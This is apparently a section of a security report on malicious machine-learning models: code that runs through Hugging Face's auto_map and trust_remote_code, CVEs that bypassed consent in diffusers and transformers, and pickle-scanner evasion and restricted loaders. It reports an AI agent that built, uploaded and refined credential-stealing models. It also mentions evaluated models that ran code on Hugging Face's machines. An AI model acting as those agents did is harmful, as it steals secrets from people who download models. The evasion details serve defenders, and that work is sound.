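### How a configuration file can run code

Victims of the Privacy Filter attack had to start a script themselves. With Hugging Face's `transformers` library, an ordinary call to load a model can also run a repository's Python code. The publisher sets this up in `config.json`, with an entry called `auto_map`:

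```json
{
  "model_type": "example",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
  }
}
```

The last entry means that a program requesting a text-generating model should get the class `ExampleModel` from the file `modeling_example.py`. When the user calls `from_pretrained()`, the library downloads `config.json`, reads this entry and by default stops unless the user has consented by passing `trust_remote_code=True`. With that consent, the library downloads the Python file, imports it and creates the model from the class before loading the weights. Malicious code in the file therefore runs with all the user's permissions and can install a trojan even if the repository keeps its weights in safetensors.

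The `trust_remote_code=True` setting is a weak warning because people who work with new models get used to switching it on. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model loaded this way. When the setting is missing, the error message includes a link for inspecting the code, but also the exact argument that makes the error go away. Siddiq and colleagues examined over 600 developer discussions about this setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves.

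### Flaws in the consent step

Consent also depends on the library asking for it every time. In *FaceHugger*, published on 27 July, Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran showed that `diffusers` did not always ask. This Hugging Face library loads models that generate images, video and audio, and has about seven million downloads a month.

In `diffusers`, the function that downloaded a repository also checked it for custom code, but a later step determined separately which code to load. If the two results differed, code could run without the user's consent. In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps derived a file name differently, so the loader found a file of custom code that the check had missed.

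CVE-2026-45804 was a timing flaw. The library fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. If an attacker changed the repository in between, the library checked the old version and the loader used the new one. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack needed a fresh download. But the owner of a popular repository could keep switching between a harmless version and a malicious one until some downloads fell into the gap. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists a proof of concept but no active attacks.

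Three more variants share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from another, but the library checked only the first repository's list of files. The other two involved models in a local folder, which the library loaded without calling the download function that contained the check.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, dates it to 1 May. The fix was available almost three months before the full description was published.

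The `transformers` library has had similar flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-4372 let attackers run code even when the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. According to its GCVE (2026) record, a field in `config.json could` name another repository, and the library would download and run Python code from there. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. Another GCVE (2026) record, for CVE-2026-5241, describes a flaw in how version 5.2.0 loaded a model type called LightGlue. The library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the repository's own configuration file, so an attacker could enable remote code without the user's consent.

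SCA does help here, because these are published flaws in ordinary packages. If a company keeps both libraries up to date, the consent step works as described, at least until someone finds another bypass.

### Malicious models published by an AI agent

Writing a convincing loader used to take an attacker some time. In November 2026, JFrog published a post describing a set of credential-stealing models that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the post.

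On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Its `auto_map` pointed to Python files that collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and keys. They also collected access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. Two pickle files contained the same payload, and the model's chat template contained another attempt to run code. PyTorch's restricted loading mode blocks the pickles but has no effect on the Python files.

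Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine it came from and published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key, a database password and the task list of ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security that was running on GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the campaign came from inside an ARTEX task, but it couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

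The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loads. Five hours after the first model, it published a second one under a new account name. The second model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

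The payload used an access key stored in the code to save the stolen data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the only connection visible to a firewall would have been to a site that the company's developers use every day. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but blocking them from uploading to it.

This campaign shows that an agent can produce a second version that is harder to detect within hours of the first. But it was one short campaign that JFrog caught early, so it isn't evidence that agents already publish many malicious models.

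### Reading the code and fixing the version

A reviewer often has a manageable amount of code to read. Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that a library imports first and traced which others could run during loading. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run, or about one and a half per repository. Their tracing may have missed some files, since a program can decide what to import while it is running, but a reviewer can usually start with a few files and follow the imports. For a repository like the fake Privacy Filter, the reviewer would start with whatever script the user would run when following the model card.

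It helps to ignore names and comments and look at where data comes from and where it goes. The Privacy Filter loader ran text from the internet as a system command. A checksum function has no need to do that, and it is hard to see why any part of a model loader would. The disabled certificate check, the encoded address and the blanket error handling each have innocent uses, but all three in one short function should be enough to reject the repository.

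A review of a model's code doesn't cover changes made afterwards. Users can pin a Hugging Face model by passing a commit's hash as the `revision` when loading it. Otherwise, the library fetches the newest version. Zaban and Shani found that some loading paths in `transformers` could pick up a newer version of the code partway through a load, after the user had given consent. The library printed a warning and ran the code anyway. The publisher could then delete the malicious commit from the history, leaving nothing for an investigator to find on the hub.

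Pinning has two gaps. An `auto_map` entry can point to code in a different repository, which must be pinned separately with `code_revision`. And pinning freezes only the files in the repository, so a pinned copy of the Privacy Filter loader would still have fetched the attacker's latest command every time it ran.

Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections closes that second gap. Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommended this to Mascellino, along with separating networks and protecting credentials. A loader that can reach only the model hub can't fetch a command from elsewhere, but it could still get a payload from the hub itself, as in the Rapid7 case.

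### Following the data automatically

Taint analysis automates the question of where data comes from and where it goes. The tool marks data from certain places, called sources, and follows it through the program without running it. If marked data reaches a dangerous function, called a sink, the tool reports it. For a loader like the fake Privacy Filter's, the analysis would go like this:

| Step in the script | What the tool records |
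|---|---|
| Download a document from a web address | The document is marked, because it comes from a source |
| Take one field from the document | The field is marked too |
| Pass the field to a function that runs system commands | Marked data has reached a sink, so the tool raises an alert |

Neither the function's name nor the decoy code around it affects this analysis. In an ordinary loader, the downloaded data goes to a function that reads weights and never reaches one that runs commands.

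*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) describes MalHug, an early system for detecting malicious code on model hubs. MalHug extracts code from pickle files, Keras models and the scripts that some datasets use to load their data. It searches this code for risky functions, then applies taint analysis to any it finds. One rule flags system information that ends up in a network request. Separate text patterns cover things that taint analysis can't easily mark, such as shell commands written as text.

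The researchers ran MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It covered about 706,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found nine malicious dataset scripts and 91 malicious models, of which 76 were pickle-based and 15 were Keras files. MalHug did not examine the loader scripts that come with models, so these results don't measure how well it would detect malicious loader scripts.

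The nine dataset scripts are the closer comparison. One ran its payload when the program created an object from a class in the script, and the payload sent details of the operating system and running processes to an outside server. At the time, Hugging Face's `datasets` library ran such scripts by default, and Hugging Face was planning to require `trust_remote_code=True` for them. Zaban and Shani recount a later attack, in July 2026, in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own machines. OpenAI attributed that intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards.

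MalHug's first step shows why searching for function names isn't enough. It found 4,639 uses of risky functions, and 91.2% of them were `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. The researchers found no malicious use of `getattr`. Taint analysis removes some of these false alarms, but not all. An ordinary program may read the user's hub access key from an environment variable and send it to Hugging Face to download a private model. The payload in JFrog's case also read environment variables and sent them to Hugging Face, so a rule that checked only where data came from and where it went would flag both.

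The number of malicious files MalHug missed is unknown because no good collection of labelled examples existed to test it on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risky functions may be incomplete and that attackers could disguise code to defeat the analysis. Experienced reviewers checked the results by hand, and some of the finds were researchers' demonstrations.

### Language models as code reviewers

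Language models can check whether a whole script's behaviour fits its stated purpose, which might help detect a checksum function that computes no checksum. However, the available tests used software packages, not model loaders.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested whether a range of models could tell malicious packages from safe ones. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of malicious packages that a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across models, where 1 is perfect. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too. Longer packages were harder to analyse, but model size and prompt wording made no clear difference. The paper recommends using language models to pick out suspicious packages for a person to review.

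*MalTotal* (2026) applied language models to packages in several programming languages, and no single model performed best in all of them. The system also performed well on 260 malicious Python and JavaScript packages published after January 2025. The two main models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were released before then, so they couldn't have seen those packages in training. Both models are now old, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

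Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble on a hub where malicious repositories are rare. Suppose 4 in every 10,000 are malicious, close to the rate Ali and Case found for model files on Hugging Face. A reviewer that caught all four and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms. That is far too many for someone checking a whole hub. But a company that brings in a few dozen models a year would see a false alarm only once every few years, so it could have a person read every script the language model flags.

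## Why do scanners that read the pickle file still miss malicious ones?

Most of the malicious models that researchers have found carry their code in a pickle rather than a script. Pickle scanners read the pickle's instructions without running them and report which functions it would import. This gives a defender much more information than an antivirus signature does. But to catch a payload, a scanner has to open the file, parse it the same way the real loader does, and classify the imported function as dangerous. Malicious files have evaded scanners at each of these steps.

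### From the file to a verdict

PickleScan, an open-source tool by Matthieu Maitre, is the most widely used pickle scanner. Given a PyTorch model, it works like this:

1. It opens the container, normally a ZIP archive, and finds the pickles inside.
2. It goes through each pickle's instructions in order, without executing them.
3. It notes every module and function that the instructions would import.
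4. It looks up each import in its lists of safe and unsafe functions.

For the 57-byte pickle of the complex number 1+2j, the third step produces one import, `complex` from the `builtins` module. The report for a malicious model lists the dangerous import and ends with a count of infected files. The tool's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows such a report for a demonstration model whose pickle calls a function that runs text as code.

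As Ohayon and colleagues note, scanners of this type identify which functions a pickle uses but not how it uses them. PickleScan labels a function "suspicious" if it is on neither its safe list nor its unsafe list, so the report may still flag a dangerous function that the unsafe list omits. But many harmless models also import functions that are on neither list, so users have little reason to worry about the label.

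ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, extends the same idea to Keras and TensorFlow files and ranks its findings from low to critical. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads a file like a string and looks for unsafe code signatures. ModelAudit, which Promptfoo documents, has separate scanners for different file types. All three tools depend on somebody having listed the dangerous functions in advance.

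Scanners that read the pickle file appeal to model hubs because they are fast. When Ali and Case timed the tools, the median scan took 0.07 seconds with PickleScan and 2.3 seconds with ModelScan, and neither tool had to load the model.

### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone commits a change. Five scanners contribute results:

| Scanner | What it checks | What the user sees |
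|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware and, more recently, dangerous pickles | A badge on the file |
| PickleScan | The functions that a pickle imports | A list of imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | Attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats | A verdict and a report |
| JFrog's scanner | Code in model files, and whether it looks harmful | A verdict |
| VirusTotal | Results from dozens of antivirus engines | A verdict and a link to the public report |

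VirusTotal (2025) announced its addition to Hugging Face's scanners in October 2025. Hugging Face's older documentation still describes ClamAV as unable to detect pickle attacks, a claim Cisco has since disputed. Ohayon and colleagues name ModelScan as one of the hub's scanners, but the hub's page on Protect AI names Guardian, the company's commercial product. Tests of the open-source ModelScan therefore don't show how well Guardian works.

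If any file in a repository gets an unsafe result, the hub displays a warning, and the user decides what to do. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge is not evidence that the file is safe. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the import check is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

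When Ali and Case confirmed 41 malicious models in spring 2026, Hugging Face's scanners had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. In September, 29 of the 41 were still on the hub. These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because 24 of the repositories had "bypass" in their names and were apparently built to get past a scanner. But an attacker can also build a model to get past a scanner, and would give it a less obvious name.

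### Seven repaired flaws

In 2025, Sonatype and JFrog disclosed seven flaws in PickleScan, and its maintainer has since fixed them. The details below come from Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* and KBI.Media's *PyTorch Users at Risk*, a repost of JFrog's account.

| Flaw | Found by | What went wrong | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1716 | Sonatype | A pickle could install a malicious package without an alert | Recognising the function |
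| CVE-2025-1889 | Sonatype | PickleScan chose which files in an archive to read by their extensions | Opening the file |
| CVE-2025-1944 | Sonatype | PickleScan crashed on an archive with inconsistent file names | Reading the file |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Sonatype | Altered settings in the archive's headers hid a pickle | Reading the file |
| CVE-2025-10155 | JFrog | A misleading extension made PickleScan use the wrong parser | Reading the file |
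| CVE-2025-10156 | JFrog | PickleScan stopped at a checksum error that PyTorch ignores | Reading the file |
| CVE-2025-10157 | JFrog | An entry for a package did not cover its submodules | Recognising the function |

PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed the four flaws Sonatype found, and version 0.0.31 fixed the three JFrog found. JFrog reported its three on 29 June 2025 and the fixes came out on 2 September, so those flaws stayed open for at least two months after JFrog found them. Older copies of PickleScan still have the flaws, although an SCA tool would report the outdated version.

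### Lists that leave functions out

A denylist only works if it names every function an attacker could use. Python's standard library alone contains thousands of functions, and a machine with PyTorch installed usually has dozens of other packages. Every scanner lists the functions meant for running commands, but many others run a command or Python code as a minor part of some other job, and their names don't indicate this.

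Researchers keep finding functions that the lists omit. According to ReversingLabs, the security company Checkmarx found several that could run code but were missing from PickleScan's list. In September 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on the hub and no scanner detected it, which confirmed that the problem extended to the hub. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes this test and introduces a scanner that uses an allowlist instead.

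A scanner can also fail because of how it compares names. In CVE-2025-10157, PickleScan had the right package on its list but looked only for an exact match, so it didn't match a pickle that imported from one of the package's submodules, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025). In JFrog's test, PickleScan labelled the import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

JFrog still favours denylists. It argues that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch the check off, while a dedicated research team can keep a denylist current. JFrog has an interest in this argument because it sells a scanner backed by such a team, but its concern about developers is reasonable. However, users notice gaps in an allowlist because harmless models fail to load, while a gap in a denylist goes unnoticed until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

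Flagging more functions doesn't solve the problem either. Ali and Case point out that the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments, so flagging another function risks flagging models that use it legitimately.

### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

A scanner with a complete blocklist can still miss a payload if it reads the file differently from PyTorch. According to JFrog, PickleScan depends on interpreting files exactly as PyTorch would.

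That premise did not hold for two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in early 2025. Each contained a pickle with a payload at the beginning and a damaged instruction soon afterwards, a technique ReversingLabs called nullifAI. The payload connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

The payload still ran despite the damage to the pickle file because Python runs each pickle instruction as it reaches it. By the time the loader reports an error at the broken instruction, it has already run everything before that point. PickleScan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped at the error and reported no threat.

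ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test. It made a pickle that wrote a short text file to disk, then made a copy with one extra byte that broke the pickle near its end. PickleScan raised an alert for the intact pickle, but for the broken one it printed an error without mentioning the dangerous function. Loading the broken pickle also ended in an error, but it still wrote the text file. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles.

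The archive flaws in the table worked in a similar way. PickleScan uses Python's ZIP module, which rejects an archive if its checksums are wrong. PyTorch's own ZIP reader skips that check, so PyTorch could load a malicious model that PickleScan had failed to scan.

In several of these cases PickleScan reported an error rather than calling the file safe, and whether the payload got through depended on how the error was handled. PickleScan returns 0 if it finds nothing, 1 if it finds malware and 2 if the scan fails. A company's download script that blocks a model only when the result is 1 will let through every file whose scan fails. ModelScan also returns 2 for a failed scan, and 3 if it was given no file of a type it supports. It lists the files it skipped only if the user asks.

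JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This does little harm, since a legitimate model seldom has a corrupt archive, and the publisher can upload a new copy if it does. The rule would have blocked JFrog's archive with bad checksums and ReversingLabs' broken pickle even before the fixes. It doesn't help when a scanner finishes normally without checking the payload.

### Containers that stay closed

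A scanner can't inspect a pickle inside an archive it can't open. The publisher of the two nullifAI models had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The 7z format also made the attack less practical, because `torch.load()` can't open a 7z archive and a victim would have had to unpack it first. ReversingLabs considered the models more like a proof of concept than a finished attack. It reported them on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

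CVE-2025-1889 was a flaw in PickleScan, which used file extensions to decide which files in a model archive were pickles. PyTorch doesn't rely on extensions, so it would load a pickle that the scanner had skipped.

Part of the difficulty is that PyTorch files come in many formats. The library has changed its format several times, and Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* lists eight variants, four of which `torch.load()` can read. Some are ZIP archives, one is a TAR archive and one is a series of pickles placed end to end. A single file can be valid in two formats at once, with a harmless model in one and a backdoored model in the other. Other libraries add their own containers and compression methods. Scanner developers have to write code to handle each of these and keep up with every change.

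*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* gives an early measurement of the hub's coverage, using data from March 2024. Of 13,466 files in formats that the study considered unsafe, Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 5,137 and left 8,329 (62%) unflagged. The study did not show that any of the unflagged files were malicious, so the 62% is not a miss rate, although people sometimes read it as one. A flag didn't mean that a file was malicious either, because the scanner also marked ordinary imports with a milder colour.

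The study attributes the low coverage mainly to a scanner that handled only pickle-based files. That explains most of the gap, since 4,857 of the unflagged files were in NumPy, ONNX or HDF5 format. But another 3,461 were PyTorch or plain pickle files, which the scanner was supposed to cover, and the study doesn't explain why the scanner didn't flag them. Hugging Face has since added several scanners, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

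### A test with 29 variants

Ali and Case tested four static scanners against 25 pickle variants that used published evasion techniques. In 15 variants, they changed the function that the pickle called, and in the other 10, they changed the container or the way the pickle was written. Every payload tried to read a private login key.

| Scanner | Function substitutions caught (of 15) | Container and parsing variants caught (of 10) |
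|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 7 | 2 |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 11 | 3 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 14 | 5 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 15 | 3 |

The remaining four variants abused TensorFlow functions. PickleScan and Fickling don't support the TensorFlow format. ModelScan and ModelAudit raised alerts on some of these files, but Ali and Case did not count them as detections because the tools raised the same alerts on harmless models.

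The scanners had much more trouble with containers than with functions. Five of the ten container variants were compressed files, and none of the four scanners caught any of those five. Running all four together would have caught every substituted function but only half of the container variants, no more than ModelAudit caught by itself. Using several scanners therefore helps when their lists have different gaps, but not when none of them opens the container.

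ModelAudit missed only one of the function substitutions, a file on which it hung. A company that uses ModelAudit needs to set a time limit on scans and should treat a scan that times out like any other failed scan.

Fickling's low score on containers may be partly due to how Ali and Case ran it. They write that Fickling can't parse PyTorch's containers, but Trail of Bits describes a separate Fickling module that parses them. Ali and Case give Fickling's version number but don't say whether they used that module in the test.

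The test used techniques that researchers had published because they defeated scanners, together with a few functions that every tool already listed, so its results don't estimate how many malicious models scanners miss in practice. They do show that the problem remained after the 2025 repairs, since the PickleScan version tested came out well after them. They also show what an attacker can expect after reading the published research and trying a few files on a laptop.

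### Harmless models that use listed functions

Scanners also flag many harmless models. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and at least one tool flagged 565 of them. They inspected these by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious. The other 557 were false positives, so a reviewer would have had to check about 70 flagged models for each malicious one.

Most of these alerts come from general-purpose functions. One of them looks up part of an object by name. Harmless models use it routinely, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly, so scanners flag it. Ohayon and colleagues note that the `transformers` library automatically saves a file of training settings that uses the same function. Publishers often upload this file with the weights, and a scanner then marks the repository as unsafe even though nobody has tampered with it.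 Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of flagged files on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly.

ModelAudit, which caught the most container variants, had some additional causes of false alarms. On a set of harmless models, it flagged ordinary weight dictionaries as a known attack pattern, reported vulnerabilities based only on version numbers, and flagged the names of some model parameters as dangerous functions.

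False alarms are a nuisance for publishers too. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the publisher of a model that classifies the severity of software vulnerabilities asked how to report a warning it was "pretty sure" was wrong. Someone suggested emailing the address in the hub's documentation. The greater danger is to users, who will probably ignore the warning on a model that installs a trojan if they have already seen it on a dozen harmless ones.

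A scanner could drop the general-purpose functions from its list, but it would then miss attacks that use them. The alternative is to look at what the pickle does with each function. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the company's scanner does some of this by analysing any code it finds in a model file for signs of malicious use. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* makes a similar claim for Guardian, describing an analysis of possible execution paths. Both products are proprietary, and neither page gives enough detail to judge how well this works.

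### Turning the pickle back into Python

Fickling is an open tool that analyses the whole pickle program. It goes through the instructions with its own version of the pickle machine, but where the real machine would call a function, Fickling writes the call down as a line of Python. The result is a short script that a person can read. In simplified form, and with invented function names, a malicious model might look like this:

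```python
_var0 = run_command("...")
_var1 = rebuild_tensor("layer1", shape=(512, 512))
result = {"layer1.weight": _var1}
```

The second line rebuilds an array of weights, which the third line puts into the model. The first line makes a call whose result is never used. A program that only rebuilds a model has no reason to make such a call, so it was probably there for its side effects. Fickling checks for unused values like this one as well as for unsafe imports, and it reports the line that triggered each check. Trail of Bits treats an unsafe import as much stronger evidence than an unused value, which is best used as a supporting clue.

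Decompiling the pickle also shows the arguments passed to each function. A reviewer can see that a call passes a web address to a shell, or that a frequently flagged function only reads a harmless setting. To do this, Ohayon and colleagues built Pickle2py, which combines PickleScan's code for finding pickles with Fickling's decompiler, and used it to label their collection of models by hand. They suggest that language models could also read the resulting Python, but they did not test this.

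Like the other scanners, the decompiler has to find and parse a pickle before it can analyze it. This is consistent with Fickling catching every substituted function in the 29-variant test but only three of the ten container variants.

### Counting instructions instead of names

SafePickle, the system that Ohayon and colleagues propose, ignores function names altogether. It counts how often each type of instruction occurs in a pickle and divides by the total number of instructions:

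share of instruction *i* = (number of times *i* occurs) / (number of all instructions)

The pickle of 1+2j has 15 instructions. `REDUCE` occurs once, so its share is 1/15, or 6.7%, while `MEMOIZE` occurs five times and has a share of 33.3%. SafePickle's classifier takes only the shares of all the instructions as input. It is trained on labelled examples to recognise which combinations are typical of malicious files. The best version was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

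Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested it on their own collection of 727 files. On the files they set aside for testing, the random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 90.01%, compared with 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners.

That comparison is not quite fair, because SafePickle's 90.01% appears to average the F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the scores for PickleScan and ClamAV match the calculation for malicious files alone. SafePickle's percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with two malicious files missed and four false alarms. Those counts give an F1 score of 82.4% for malicious files, and averaging it with the score for harmless files gives exactly 90.01%. SafePickle still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin and on only 16 malicious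 files.

The results were much weaker on files from another source. When Ohayon and colleagues applied SafePickle's trained random forest to the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. In the same table, PickleScan caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 7%. The paper gives F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle and 86.79% for PickleScan. SafePickle's score looks too high, because its error rates on this collection would give an F1 of about 59%.

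A random forest trained on PickleBall's own files wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones. The classifier therefore seems to learn what normal files look like in one collection, so a company would probably have to retrain it on its own types of model.

SafePickle did best on files designed to defeat scanners. It detected all nine that Ohayon and colleagues had recreated from earlier research, most of them compressed or archived, and all five malicious files from real incidents. Neither set contained harmless files, so these results don't show how often SafePickle raises false alarms. The classifier alone can't explain the success with compressed files, because SafePickle has to unpack a pickle before counting its instructions. A conventional scanner with the same unpacking code might have caught many of these files too.

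The features limit what the classifier can detect. If someone changed the name `complex` in the example to that of another function, every share would stay the same, and the classifier couldn't tell the two files apart. A payload of a few instructions also hardly changes the shares in a model with thousands of instructions. Ohayon and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the classifier resists deliberately altered instruction counts. They have published their labelled files but not their code, which they describe as proprietary, so other researchers would have to rebuild the system to test it.

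## What do restricted loaders block, and which good models do they reject?

A restricted loader has an allowlist of the functions and classes that a model needs, and it stops with an error when a pickle refers to anything else. It doesn't try to recognise malicious files, so it blocks new payloads as well as known ones, provided that the functions they depend on aren't on the list. It also rejects harmless models that need an unlisted function.

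A restricted loader does its checks inside the program that loads the model, so a payload it never reaches doesn't run. This also avoids most of the trouble that scanners have with odd archives and damaged pickles.

### PyTorch's weights_only mode

The restricted loader most people have is PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, which dates from 2022. It uses its own version of the pickle machine, and the file *_weights_only_unpickler.py* in Debian's copy of the PyTorch 2.6.0 source shows how that version differs from Python's.

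Python's machine imports whatever a `GLOBAL` instruction names. The restricted machine instead looks the name up in a fixed dictionary of PyTorch's tensor, storage and parameter types, a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors, and a few ordinary Python types such as sets. If the name isn't there, loading stops. The restricted machine imports nothing, so a pickle can't do harm just by naming a module whose code runs on import. `REDUCE` checks the function against the dictionary again before calling it, and `BUILD` changes only objects of permitted types.

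The function `complex` happens to be on the list. If someone saves the number 1+2j with `torch.save()`, it loads normally in restricted mode. If an attacker replaces the name `complex` with that of a function that runs shell commands, the lookup fails and the machine stops before making the call. (The 57-byte version of 1+2j shown earlier would fail as well, because it uses newer instructions, such as `STACK_GLOBAL`, that the restricted machine in 2.6.0 doesn't support. PyTorch saves files in an older protocol.)

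Users at first had to switch the mode on. It became the default in PyTorch 2.6, which came out on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. PyTorch described the change as a security measure that would break some existing programs. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced it in *BC-Breaking Change* and gave as one reason that a ByteDance intern had attacked large training runs by putting code into saved models.

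The announcement and the current documentation, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, describe what happens to different kinds of file:

| What the file contains | Result in `weights_only` mode |
|---|---|
| A state dict, which is a dictionary of layer names and plain tensors | It loads |
| NumPy arrays or custom types of tensor | Loading stops until the user permits the missing functions and classes |
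| A whole saved model object | Loading stops, and PyTorch recommends turning the mode off |

The last row is awkward for defenders, because anyone who loads a whole model object has to give up the protection.

### Why people turn it off

When loading stops, the error message lists two ways to continue. The user can rerun the command with `weights_only=False`, which will probably work but lets the file run any code it contains. Or the user can keep `weights_only=True` and add the blocked function to the allowlist with `add_safe_globals()`. The message's instructions limit the first option to files from a source the user trusts, and the second to functions the user trusts.

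Turning the mode off is much less work than adding functions to the list, which can take several attempts because each error message includes only one. PyTorch provides a helper that lists all the unlisted names in a file at once, but it reads the file without running it, so it misses types that the pickle builds during loading. The user then has to decide whether each function is safe to allow, except for functions in four modules, including `os` and `sys`, which PyTorch 2.6.0 always blocks.

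Sometimes a library has already turned off restricted loading, so the user never sees the error. Kellas and colleagues describe how flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function because its models need functions that PyTorch's restricted mode doesn't permit. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the pickle and flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and few users will do that.

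To find out how common the problem is, researchers took the 1,500 most downloaded of the 4,553 Hugging Face repositories in their survey that offered only pickle models. They could examine 1,426 of these. Using Fickling, they listed the functions in each pickle and compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one pickle needed a function that wasn't on the allowlist. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

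The share of models that users can't load is probably somewhat lower. Kellas and colleagues counted a repository if any of its pickles failed, and many of the unlisted functions came from the `transformers` library, which saves training settings in a separate file that users often don't need. There were only 36 unlisted names, and a few from `transformers` and NumPy accounted for most cases, so a modest extension of the list would help many repositories.

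An administrator can override a library like flair by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. Every call to `torch.load()` then uses the restricted mode, even if the code specifies the unrestricted one. This blocks malicious files published as flair models, but it also blocks genuine flair models. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the restriction off wherever the code doesn't specify a mode. Administrators may want to check that nobody has set it on a server to get rid of an error.

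### Flaws in the restricted mode

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a model run commands even when the user had switched on `weights_only`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Hanwate (2025) explains in a comment on the bug report that PyTorch could still read an old archive format based on TAR and loaded those files without the restriction.

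The person who found the flaw noted in OSV's *PyTorch* that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. Careful users had therefore switched it on to load untrusted files. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had also switched it on with `weights_only=True` to fix an earlier vulnerability, but according to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

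PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes the flaw by refusing to load old TAR files in restricted mode. Fedora has adapted the patch for version 2.5.1, and the patch's test expects an error message that `weights_only=True` can't be used with TAR files. Anyone with a legitimate old file has to load it without the restriction or find a copy in a newer format. Version 2.6.0 came out almost three months before the public record of the flaw, so people who upgraded promptly already had the fix.

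A different kind of flaw appeared a year later. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory in restricted mode and possibly run code. An allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in how the loader handles data. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, but PyTorch's documentation now warns that memory corruption might still be possible and that restricted mode doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading a program.

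*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reports that the check can fail when someone has tampered with the surrounding Python environment.

### PickleBall: deriving the list from a library's code

PyTorch uses the same list for every model. A longer list would let more models load but also give an attacker more functions to use. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each type of model. It can do this because people normally load a model with a particular library, whose source code defines the model's class. The class definition shows what a genuine model contains, and therefore which functions its pickle should need.

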